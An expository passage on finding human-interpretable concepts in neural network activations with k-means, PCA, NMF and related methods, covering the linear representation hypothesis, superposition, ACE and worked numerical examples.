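# Finding concepts in neural network activations with k-means, PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation, and assigning them responsibility for predictions

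## What does it mean to discover concepts in a network's activations?

Concept discovery is a branch of interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. A network turns an input such as a photograph into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. Researchers search those numbers for patterns that a person could name (fur, a wheel, the colour red) and then estimate how much each pattern contributed to the answer. For image classifiers, they mostly search with k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which are general-purpose statistical methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that Elman was already using PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a simple recurrent network as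 it processed a sentence word by word.

A familiar way to explain an image classifier is to lay a heatmap over the picture, bright where the pixels mattered most to the output. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) open *CRAFT* with a case where a heatmap helps very little. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The heatmap shows which region mattered, but the viewer has to guess what in that region led to the label. The researchers' method found two concepts, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants", and both appear in photographs of people shovelling.

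Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had already proposed asking questions in everyday terms, such as how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to stripes. As part of their case against heatmaps, they trained networks on photographs with a word printed at the bottom, then asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the word mattered more to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

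### Layers, activations and logits

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a layer outputs for one input are its activations. Their number, p, is fixed, so they can be treated as a vector, or a point in a p-dimensional space. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) calls this space the layer's latent space. The final layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities using the softmax function. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) remove the softmax and explain the logit. This isolates the class being explained, because its probability would also change whenever another class's logit changed.

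Now pick a layer and cut the network there. Call everything up to and including that layer the encoder, h, and everything after it the head, g. For an input x the activations are a = h(x), and the whole classifier is

f(x) = g(h(x)).

The letters follow Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. *CRAFT* uses them the other way round. Making this cut does not change the network.

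The choice of where to cut the network still matters. If the cut is at the penultimate layer, only the final linear map remains in g. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write the logit of class k there as w_k · a + b_k, a sum of the activations with fixed weights, plus a constant. An earlier cut leaves several layers in g, so the effect of an activation on the logit can depend on all the other activations. The kinds of pattern available also vary by layer. When Kim and colleagues trained simple linear detectors at each layer of a network, the detectors for colours were accurate throughout, while those for people and objects became more accurate in later layers.

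### What a row can be

A single activation vector reveals very little by itself, so the search for concepts needs many of them. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the activation matrix A, with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the p numbers in a vector. The researcher decides what counts as one input, and that choice limits what a search can find.

The simplest choice is to make each row a whole image, but then a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives one row that mixes dog and lawn. To separate the parts, the ACE method from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cuts each image into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image), resizes every segment to the network's normal input size and runs it through the network separately. Segments have irregular outlines, so something has to fill the rest of the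 frame, and Fel and colleagues worried in *CRAFT* that this filler biases the result. They used plain crops instead, reasoning that modern training procedures routinely include cropped images, and averaged the activations for each crop over all positions in it.

One can also leave the picture uncut. The layers of a convolutional network, the usual design for images in this literature, output a vector of c numbers at each position in a grid, and each position corresponds roughly to a patch of the image. Zhang and colleagues make each position a row of A. With n images and a grid of height h and width w (here h is not the encoder), A has n × h × w rows and c columns. The last convolutional block of ResNet50 gives a 7 by 7 grid for an image of standard size, so a hundred photographs yield 4,900 rows.

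*CRAFT* criticises this choice because grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top come out as two different concepts. The rows contain no coordinates, so any such split must come from the activations themselves, which depend on a patch's surroundings as well as on the patch.

In a language model, the natural choice for a row is a token, a word or word fragment that the model processes as one unit. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) starts from the vector that a layer produces for each token in its context, and *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) does the same for program code. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, also collect one vector per token but arrange the vectors as columns, so their formulas are transposed relative to those used here.

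### Concepts from examples

"Concept" has no settled definition. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common one, a notion that people can describe in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Under this definition, a concept vector is a vector in activation space that someone takes to represent such a notion.

The first widely used way to find a direction for a concept relies on people to supply examples. For the concept "striped", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the encoder and records each picture's activation vector a. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by finding a vector c and a constant b such that a · c + b is high for striped pictures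 and low for random ones. Kim and colleagues call c a concept activation vector. It points towards the striped side, at right angles to the flat surface that separates the two sides in activation space.

Once the analyst has the direction c, they can shift the activations of zebra photographs slightly along it and check whether the zebra logit increases. The score that Kim and colleagues report is the share of photographs for which it does.

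Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and keep the concept only if its score differs consistently from 0.5. In one network, this check ruled out "dotted" as a concept behind "zebra" despite its high score. A vector also reflects anything else its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

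### Doing without the examples

The statistical check protects against meaningless vectors, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought to test. Ghorbani and colleagues' main complaint is that a person has to collect examples for every concept, the list of possible concepts is endless, and people may pick the wrong ones.

In the network they studied, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They looked through 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst who had collected pictures of balls, hoops and wooden floors would have got a respectable-looking score for each and missed the jerseys. Yeh and colleagues worry more generally that several concepts can each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that drives it remains undiscovered.

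Unsupervised methods return vectors before anyone has named the concepts. People then look at the inputs that match each vector most strongly and try to say what those inputs share. Until they have done this, the vector is only a candidate concept. Lee and colleagues point out that these methods still require labelling effort. People also don't always agree on the labels. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe discovered image concepts in one word, a little over half, on average, chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), a study of clusters of word vectors in a language model, sets clusters aside as "uninterpretable" if people can find no common thread, but allows that the model may have learned a relation between the words that humans fail to grasp.

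### One form, two steps

K-means, PCA and NMF look like quite different procedures. Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that all of them, as used for concept discovery, solve versions of one problem. Suppose the analyst wants k concepts. The method looks for a matrix V with k columns, each a concept vector of length p, and a matrix U with n rows and k columns, such that

A ≈ UVᵀ.

V is the dictionary, the set of concepts. U holds the codes: the entry in row i and column j is the amount of concept j in input i. Written out for a single input, the formula is ordinary addition,

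aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ,

so the activations of a photograph become so much of the first concept vector plus so much of the second, and so on. "≈" has an exact meaning here. The ideal U and V minimise the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and the entries of UVᵀ. Whatever the concepts fail to reproduce is the residual, A − UVᵀ.

The three methods differ in the restrictions they place on the solution. K-means assigns each input exactly one concept, PCA requires the concept vectors to be orthogonal, and NMF allows no negative numbers in either matrix.

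A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network that represents each activation vector using a few entries from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the vector from those entries. It fits the same form, with a trained network computing U and a limit on the number of nonzero entries in each row.

Finding U and V is the extraction step. The second step divides responsibility for the prediction among the concepts. This responsibility is called importance, relevance or attribution, depending on the paper. To measure it, researchers change the amount of one concept in u, feed the rebuilt activations uVᵀ into the head g, which is the other half of the network, and see how the logit changes. In the image work that Fel and colleagues unify, researchers do both steps separately for each class, so A covers images of one class only. *CRAFT* uses the images that the network assigns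 to the class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels.

A second step is needed because the first can find concepts that don't affect the prediction. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of St Bernards. Many such pictures could contain grass, and grass changes the activations, so the dictionary V needs a "grass" vector to reconstruct them well. But the quantity that the extraction step minimises involves only A, U and V, not the head g or the logit. If the head gives no weight to the grass direction, doubling the grass in the activations would leave the score for "St Bernard" unchanged.

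The St Bernard example is a thought experiment, but Ghorbani and colleagues measured something close to it. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, often enough to form a coherent cluster, but by their importance score the lettering "Police" mattered to the prediction and the asphalt didn't. Basketball jerseys also only accompany the object being classified, yet they were important to the prediction. Nobody could have told which of these concepts mattered just by looking at the pictures.

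### A small example

Four inputs and two neurons are enough to work every method by hand. One neuron responds to eyes and the other to a mouth. Each input gives a vector of two activations, so A has four rows and two columns. The head computes the logit of a single class as 2 × eyes − 1 × mouth.

| Input | Eyes | Mouth | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| P2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
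| P4 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The example is easier than real cases in two ways. Its head is linear, as at the penultimate layer of a real classifier, and its neurons are already named. In real networks, a single neuron often helps represent several concepts, as Shafran and colleagues note, so researchers look for vectors that combine neurons instead of reading neurons one at a time.

P2 scores 2 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 10, to which "eyes" contributes 12 and "mouth" contributes −2. This division assumes that "eyes" and "mouth" are the concepts. A method that returns other concept vectors has to divide the same 10 differently.

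## Why expect concepts to be directions or clusters?

An extraction method always returns k vectors, because every activation matrix has a best approximation of the form UVᵀ, whatever the network is doing. Those vectors can stand for the network's own concepts only if the network combines concepts by adding vectors, or at least sorts its inputs into groups. Researchers call the additive assumption the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The survey counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, and a large share of them simply assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

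### Reading, inserting and adding

The phrase covers three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that, for some vector r, the dot product r · a measures how much of the concept an input with activations a contains. The second is that adding some vector v to the activations makes the network behave as if the input contained more of the concept. The third, which the approximation A ≈ UVᵀ needs, is that the activations as a whole are sums of concept vectors.

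Much of the evidence is that linear detectors, such as Kim and colleagues', can read concepts from a network's activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, cite a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio in which such detectors worked increasingly well in the deeper layers of vision networks. Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect linear detectors to work. A neuron typically starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick up a linearly stored concept in a single step. But a detector can also pick up a concept, such as the grass behind a St Bernard, that the rest of the network ignores.

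To test insertion, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge. Inserting one concept without disturbing the others requires more than linearity. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that the concepts also have to be logically independent, and that the network has to store them in directions that are orthogonal under a suitable version of the dot product.

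The idea that activations are sums goes back to word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if both pairs differed by the same gender vector. But Lee and colleagues report that, with one well-known set of word vectors, this arithmetic gave the right answer for 75% of analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who studied two language models and found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

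### When a cluster is also a direction

K-means relies on a different assumption, that inputs sharing a concept have activations close to each other and far from those of other inputs. In the example with two neurons, P1 = (3, 1) and P2 = (6, 2) lie on one line from the origin, so judged by direction they contain the same concept, and P2 contains twice as much of it. But P1 is √10 (about 3.16) from P2 and only √8 (about 2.83) from P3 = (1, 3), which points in a different direction. Conversely, a tight cluster surrounded by other clusters is easy to find by distance, but no linear detector can separate it from its neighbours.

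A cluster's centre can still yield a direction. We can write each activation vector as a = uv + e, where u is the amount of the concept, v is its direction and e is everything else in the input. We then subtract the average activation over inputs without the concept from the average over inputs with it. If e has the same average in both groups, it cancels, which leaves v multiplied by the difference in the average amount of the concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, credit this estimate to Pahde and colleagues. If pictures with basketball jerseys also contain more wooden floor, e doesn't cancel, and some of the floor ends up in the jersey vector. Without the subtraction, the centre also contains whatever all the inputs have in common.

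### More concepts than neurons

A layer with p neurons has at most p orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store the extra concepts in directions that are not orthogonal.

Concepts with overlapping vectors can interfere with each other. For example, three concepts in two neurons could have vectors spaced evenly around a circle: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is about −0.5. Suppose the network reads each concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's vector. An input with one unit of concept 1 gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero finds the right concept. With one unit each of concepts 1 and 2, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the threshold still finds both concepts, though their readings are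 weaker. With one unit of all three, the vectors cancel out and the activations are the same as for an input with none of the concepts.

Superposition only works if few concepts are active at once. Garg and colleagues write the reading of concept i as the sum of uⱼ(rᵢ · vⱼ) over all concepts j, where the terms with j ≠ i are interference. If at most ten concepts are active, in amounts no larger than 1, then keeping each rᵢ · vⱼ with j ≠ i below 0.01 in size keeps the error in a reading within 0.1. A space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of vectors that meet this condition. Garg and colleagues prove that, if s of m concepts are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to s² log m is enough for linear reading, and that nearly that many are necessary. If any method of recovering the concepts is allowed, a number proportional to s log(m/s) is enough. A layer can therefore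 store concepts as an exact sum even when no linear detector can read them accurately.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from shared activation spaces. Both observations fit the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues don't consider it established for large language models, partly because Lecomte and colleagues showed that such mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. If the hypothesis holds, a small dictionary will miss most of what a layer stores. PCA can return at most p orthogonal vectors, so its dictionary can't grow beyond that size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes sparsity in the hypothesis by requiring non-negative codes with only a few nonzero entries.

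### The vector that writes and the vector that reads

When concept vectors overlap, a concept needs one vector to write it into the activations and another to read it out. For example, if the network with two neurons writes concept 1 as v₁ = (3, 1) and concept 2 as v₂ = (1, 3), then P1 = (3, 1) is one unit of concept 1 and P4 = (2, 6) is two units of concept 2. If we also use v₁ to read concept 1, by taking the dot product of each input's activations with v₁ and dividing by v₁ · v₁ = 10, P1 scores 1. P4 scores (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/10 = 1.2, which is higher than P1's score even though P4 contains no concept 1.

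To measure concept 1 without being affected by concept 2, the reading vector r₁ must satisfy r₁ · v₁ = 1 and r₁ · v₂ = 0. The only solution is r₁ = (3/8, −1/8), which gives 1 for P1, 2 for P2 and 0 for both P3 and P4. Doumanoglou and colleagues call v₁ the encoding direction and r₁ the decoding direction. Garg and colleagues make the same point with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Each reading vector has to be orthogonal to the other concept's writing vector, but the two writing vectors need not be orthogonal to each other. If all the writing vectors are orthogonal, as PCA requires, each concept's reading and writing vectors point in the same direction.

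Confusing reading vectors with writing vectors distorts an explanation. The head in the example computes 2 × eyes − 1 × mouth, so adding v₁ raises the logit by 5, while adding (3, −1), a vector of the same length in the direction of r₁, raises it by 7. The gap is larger for concept 2, where adding v₂ changes the logit by −1 and adding a vector of the same length along r₂ changes it by −5. Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors are reading vectors, since they come from linear detectors, but the zebra test shifts activations along them. Pahde and colleagues argued in 2024 that this test should use writing vectors instead. The columns of V are writing vectors, because the method adds them up to rebuild the activations.

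Doumanoglou and colleagues tried to recover both directions without labels, using artificial data with known answers. Each image had two patches, and each patch contained a large amount of one of three concepts and small amounts of the other two. A patch's activations were eight numbers, the sum of the three concept vectors in random amounts, noise along two directions and a constant 10 in every coordinate. The method looks for linear detectors that assign each patch to few concepts. It then estimates each concept's writing vector from how activations vary with the detector's output, using only patches with a large amount of that concept. Patches with little of concept 1 have more of concept 2 or 3, so comparing them with patches high in concept 1 would mix the other concepts' vectors into the estimate.

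Each detector matched exactly one true concept. After subtracting averages, the recovered amounts had a typical error of 0.06, where concepts that were present had amounts between 2.75 and 5. The method penalises overlap between each concept's reading vector and the other concepts' writing vectors. Without this penalty, the detectors still found the right patches, but the error rose to 0.31.

The researchers argue, without running the three methods, that none of them could solve this example. The true vectors contain negative numbers, which NMF can't produce, and they aren't orthogonal, while PCA finds only orthogonal vectors. The constant also shifts all the k-means centres towards the same positive region. The argument is correct for these data, but the data come from the same additive model that the new method is based on. Nobody knows the right answer for real networks, so the researchers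 instead altered images to increase a detector's reading and recorded which way the activations moved. In two image classifiers, about 90% of the estimated writing vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that movement, where 1 means the same direction.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. Lee and colleagues list several examples, including the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle in two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Suppose Monday is at angle zero on a circle of radius 1 and each following day is about 51 degrees further round. Projecting each day onto Monday's direction then gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The projection is enough to identify Monday but not to distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

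Defenders of linearity can reply that a circle lies in a plane, so any day can still be written as a weighted sum of two vectors. The circle rules out one direction per concept but is compatible with the additive formula. Smith drew a related distinction in 2024 between a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, and a weak one, that they represent some features that way. Circles are evidence against the strong version. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is very hard to refute.

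Another reply is that researchers may have tested the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues trained linear detectors on a model of the board game Othello. The detectors were right only 62–75% of the time when distinguishing white pieces from black, but 99% of the time when distinguishing "my" pieces from "yours". The reply is good in this case, but researchers could use it to explain away any failure. Lee and colleagues therefore want claims of linearity to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

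If the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, PCA can reconstruct the circle exactly from two vectors, but neither vector need correspond to a day. K-means with seven centres could find the days but would lose their order. Multi-dimensional concept discovery, which gives a concept several directions, could represent the whole plane as one concept. Insertion also becomes harder to interpret, because the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the circle's centre, far from every day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that the network's outputs change smoothly from one day to another when researchers move the activations along the curve instead of a straight line.

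### Regions with curved boundaries

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that a network doesn't need to make concepts linearly separable, even if it makes classes linearly separable. Their example has four classes, which can be placed at the corners of a square, with tiger at (1, 1), lion at (1, −1), zebra at (−1, −1) and cow at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but the two striped animals are at opposite corners. For any reading vector, the readings of tiger and zebra add up to zero, and so do those of lion and cow, so no threshold can have both striped animals above it and both plain ones below.

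Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the concept activation vector with a region. An analyst still supplies examples with and without the concept (200 of each in most of their tests), but the classifier can draw a curved boundary around several clusters. The score for a class is the share of its inputs that fall inside the region. At the penultimate layer, they compared this score and the one based on the vector with the true share of inputs that have the concept.

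| Data | Correlation, regions | Correlation, vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours regions by design. The region score measures whether a class has the concept, while the vector score measures whether more of the concept would raise the prediction. A low vector score is correct if the network ignores the concept, even when the concept is present in every picture. The accuracy of the detectors is better evidence for the objection, because curved boundaries classified new examples substantially better than straight ones, especially in the last layers.

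There is a good argument for treating concepts as directions at the penultimate layer, where each logit is a linear function of the activations. If the two striped animals are at opposite corners of a square and the two plain ones are at the other corners, no logit can be high for both striped animals and low for both plain ones, so "stripes" can't affect the output as a single concept. The argument fails at earlier layers, because the layers that follow can combine separate clusters. Linear boundaries are still sometimes enough. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's study of a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, a linear boundary identified each of five tumour grades with 90–100% accuracy.

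A linear method applied to the square would miss the stripes. K-means with four centres would return the four species. A vector along the first coordinate would separate cats from hoofed animals, which is a sensible concept, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect that another was missing.

### A signal in the highest activations

Even a well-chosen vector can fail to clearly pick out most of the places where its concept appears. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models, which process text or images as a series of tokens. They compared the scores of tokens that people had labelled with a concept to the scores of tokens from inputs without it. On a set of photographs, even in the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without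 the concept. But most images with the concept had at least one token that did.

Judging an image by its highest token therefore worked better than averaging. On photographs of everyday scenes, the highest token gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly (F1 penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens could pass the threshold. The advantage also held when k-means centres served as the concept vectors. With sparse autoencoder features, the choice of threshold made little difference.

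Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. They prove that, in a simplified model, attention aligned with a concept widens the gaps between the concept's readings from layer to layer. At first, the gaps between the highest readings widen most.

All of this is compatible with concepts being directions, since the detector still takes a dot product and applies a threshold. A defender of this view could add that human labels cover every patch of a car, while the network may need only a few of them to detect the car. But it is harder to read codes as amounts, because a middling score may mean a little of the concept or none. Averaging over a whole picture can also hide a concept that is clear in a few patches. K-means also gives a doubtful patch the same weight as a clear one, because its codes are all-or-nothing. Goldberg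 and colleagues tested only transformers, so it is unclear how far this applies to the convolutional networks used in most of the image work.

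## How does k-means find concepts?

K-means sorts the rows of the activation matrix A into k clusters and represents each cluster by a single vector, its centre. If c(i) is the cluster that contains row i, the method looks for the clusters and centres that minimise the total squared distance from the rows to their centres,

E = Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − v_c(i)‖².

K-means starts with k provisional centres and alternates two steps, because comparing every possible grouping of thousands of rows would take far too long. It assigns each row to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its rows. Neither step can increase E, because a row only moves to a closer centre, and the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. There are finitely many ways to group the rows, so the assignments eventually stop changing. The final grouping may not be the best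 one, which is why Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, restarted the procedure ten times.

We can write the result as A ≈ UVᵀ by making the centres the columns of V. Each row of U has a 1 in the column of that row's cluster and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the row by Vᵀ gives that cluster's centre, so E is the sum of the squared entries of the residual, A − UVᵀ. Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The centres of these activations are averages of non-negative numbers, so they can't contain negative numbers either, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out.

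### Two clusters in the small example

If k = 2 and the centres start at P2 = (6, 2) and P4 = (2, 6), then P1 = (3, 1) is at squared distance 10 from P2 and 26 from P4, so it joins P2. By symmetry, P3 joins P4. E is now 20. The centres then move to the averages, (4.5, 1.5) for {P1, P2} and (1.5, 4.5) for {P3, P4}. Each input is now at squared distance 2.5 from its centre, so E falls to 10. Another round of assignments changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

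| Input | Activations | Rebuilt activations | Logit | Logit after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (3, 1) | (4.5, 1.5) | 5 | 7.5 |
| P2 | (6, 2) | (4.5, 1.5) | 10 | 7.5 |
| P3 | (1, 3) | (1.5, 4.5) | −1 | −1.5 |
| P4 | (2, 6) | (1.5, 4.5) | −2 | −1.5 |

The clusters separate the inputs that are mostly eyes from those that are mostly mouth, even though P1 is closer to P3 than to P2. But P1 and P2 both have the code (1, 0), so U doesn't show that P2 contains twice as much of the concept, and the head computes the same logit from their rebuilt activations. In general, with k centres, the rebuilt activations can produce at most k different logits, however many images there are.

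### ACE, step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues applied k-means to pieces of photographs. They studied Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ran their method, ACE, on 100 of them. For each class, ACE works as follows.

1. Take 50 training images and cut each into segments at three resolutions, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. This gives 145 segments per image, or about 7,250 in all.
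2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and fill the rest of the frame with grey.
3. Run each segment through the network and record its activations at a late layer, which Ghorbani and colleagues chose as a compromise between matching textures and matching objects.
4. Run k-means on these activations with k = 25.
5. In each cluster, keep the 40 segments nearest the centre and discard the rest.
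6. Discard the rare clusters. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half the images, or if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images.
7. Rank the surviving clusters by the score that Kim and colleagues used to test stripes on zebras.

The sizes in step 6 must refer to the clusters before trimming, since 40 segments can't outnumber 50 images. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two clustering algorithms that don't need k in advance, but k-means followed by trimming worked best.

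It is not obvious which vector should count as the concept. *Sparks of Explainability* treats the cluster centre as ACE's concept vector, which fits the formula A ≈ UVᵀ. But the score in step 7 uses a reading vector trained on the cluster's segments. Goldberg and colleagues tried both k-means centres and reading vectors from detectors trained to recognise each cluster's members.

### Testing the clusters on people and on the network

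Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters were coherent by showing 30 people sets of six images and asking them to find the one that didn't belong. In 15 questions the other five images came from an ACE concept, and in another 15 they came from a concept that people had labelled by hand. Participants correctly identified the image that didn't belong 99% of the time for ACE concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones.

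In a second experiment, 30 people saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and they chose the concept as the more meaningful group 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and 77% of the answers were one of the two most common words for that concept. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head", so they recognised the same subject but disagreed about how much of it the concept covered. These results are impressive, but the participants only saw segments that had survived the trimming, so the experiments provide evidence about the core of each cluster but little about the segments further out.

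The researchers also tested whether the network needed the highest-ranked concepts. They took 1,000 new images from the same classes, cut them up in the same way and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. The network recovered about 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the five most important concepts. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right.

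Finally, they pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 such images per class. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. For classes such as zebra, then, patches of the right texture are enough for the network to classify an image correctly, even if they don't form an animal.

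### Weaknesses and repairs

Each segment can belong to only one concept, so a segment that shows a wheel on asphalt must go in either the wheel cluster or the asphalt cluster, unless there are enough similar segments to form their own cluster. Cutting at several scales helps a little, because a smaller segment may contain only the wheel, but it doesn't restore the lost amounts. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) criticises ACE because codes with a single 1 lose much of the information needed to reconstruct the original activations, as happened to P1 and P2. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced k-means with matrix factorisation, which allows an input to contain several concepts in different amounts.

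*CRAFT* avoids any bias from the grey filler by using plain crops. Resizing is another problem, because a small patch of fur enlarged to fill the frame is unlike the network's training photographs, and some clusters may reflect the enlargement. ACE also cuts up images by their pixels but looks for concepts in the activations. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis object in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* that the pieces may then not correspond to anything the network distinguishes. They instead cut each image by clustering the activations at its different positions, starting from the last layer and subdividing the segments at each earlier one.

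Even so, Kowal and colleagues blank out everything around a segment, resize the segment and run it through the network again, because the activations at one position of an uncut image also contain information about the surrounding area. An analyst has to accept either the artefacts of cutting or some information from the rest of the image.

Lambert, Soni and colleagues, in *Clustering for Explainability* (2024), avoid cutting up images by clustering activation maps instead. For a single image, the last layer of their classifier outputs 2,048 maps, each an 8 by 8 grid of activations that shows where one channel of the network responds. They make each map a row and use k-means to group maps with similar patterns. This is quick and needs no filler, but it doesn't match clusters across images, so it can't find a concept that a whole class shares.

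ACE also discards most of its data, keeping at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of about 7,250 segments, or about 14%. Ghorbani and colleagues intend to discard some of the rest, such as the grass in a picture of a police van when no other van is parked on grass. This is reasonable when explaining the class, but it is a mistake when explaining that one picture, because the grass may have changed the prediction. Zhang and colleagues address this by converting the concepts back into activations and measuring how much the explanation has lost.

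### How many clusters?

The analyst also has to choose k. ACE uses 25 clusters per class, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 by default and lets the user change it. Choosing the k with the lowest E doesn't help, because the lowest achievable E never rises as k grows and reaches zero when every row has its own centre. A common rule is to plot E against k and look for an "elbow", the point after which extra clusters reduce E much less.

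In the example with four inputs, the lowest possible values of E are 28, 10, 4 and 0 for one, two, three and four clusters. The elbow is at k = 2, which is the sensible choice here. At k = 3, the best clusters are {P1, P3}, {P2} and {P4}. P1 and P3 have little in common except that their activations are small, but k-means groups them because they are close. Their shared centre, (2, 2), has a logit of 2, whereas their real logits are 5 and −1. Adding the third cluster lowers the error but loses the distinction between P1 and P3, which were in separate clusters at k = 2.

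Too many clusters can also split one concept into several. ACE found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network treats them differently or they should be merged. Kowal and colleagues start with many clusters and then remove the noisy ones.

The silhouette score, an alternative to the elbow method, compares each row's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. When Lambert and colleagues grouped whole maps, the score fell as they went from three concepts to nine. But the score only measures how well separated the clusters are, so it could be higher for three clusters even if the network stored ten useful concepts that overlap.

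### Clusters of words in context

When each row is a token, researchers can cluster activations without cutting or resizing anything. The best-known study, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, by Dalvi and colleagues, applied hierarchical clustering rather than k-means to an early transformer language model. This method starts with each token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger increases E the least, until 1,000 remain. Recording how small clusters combine into larger ones makes it easier to change k afterwards.

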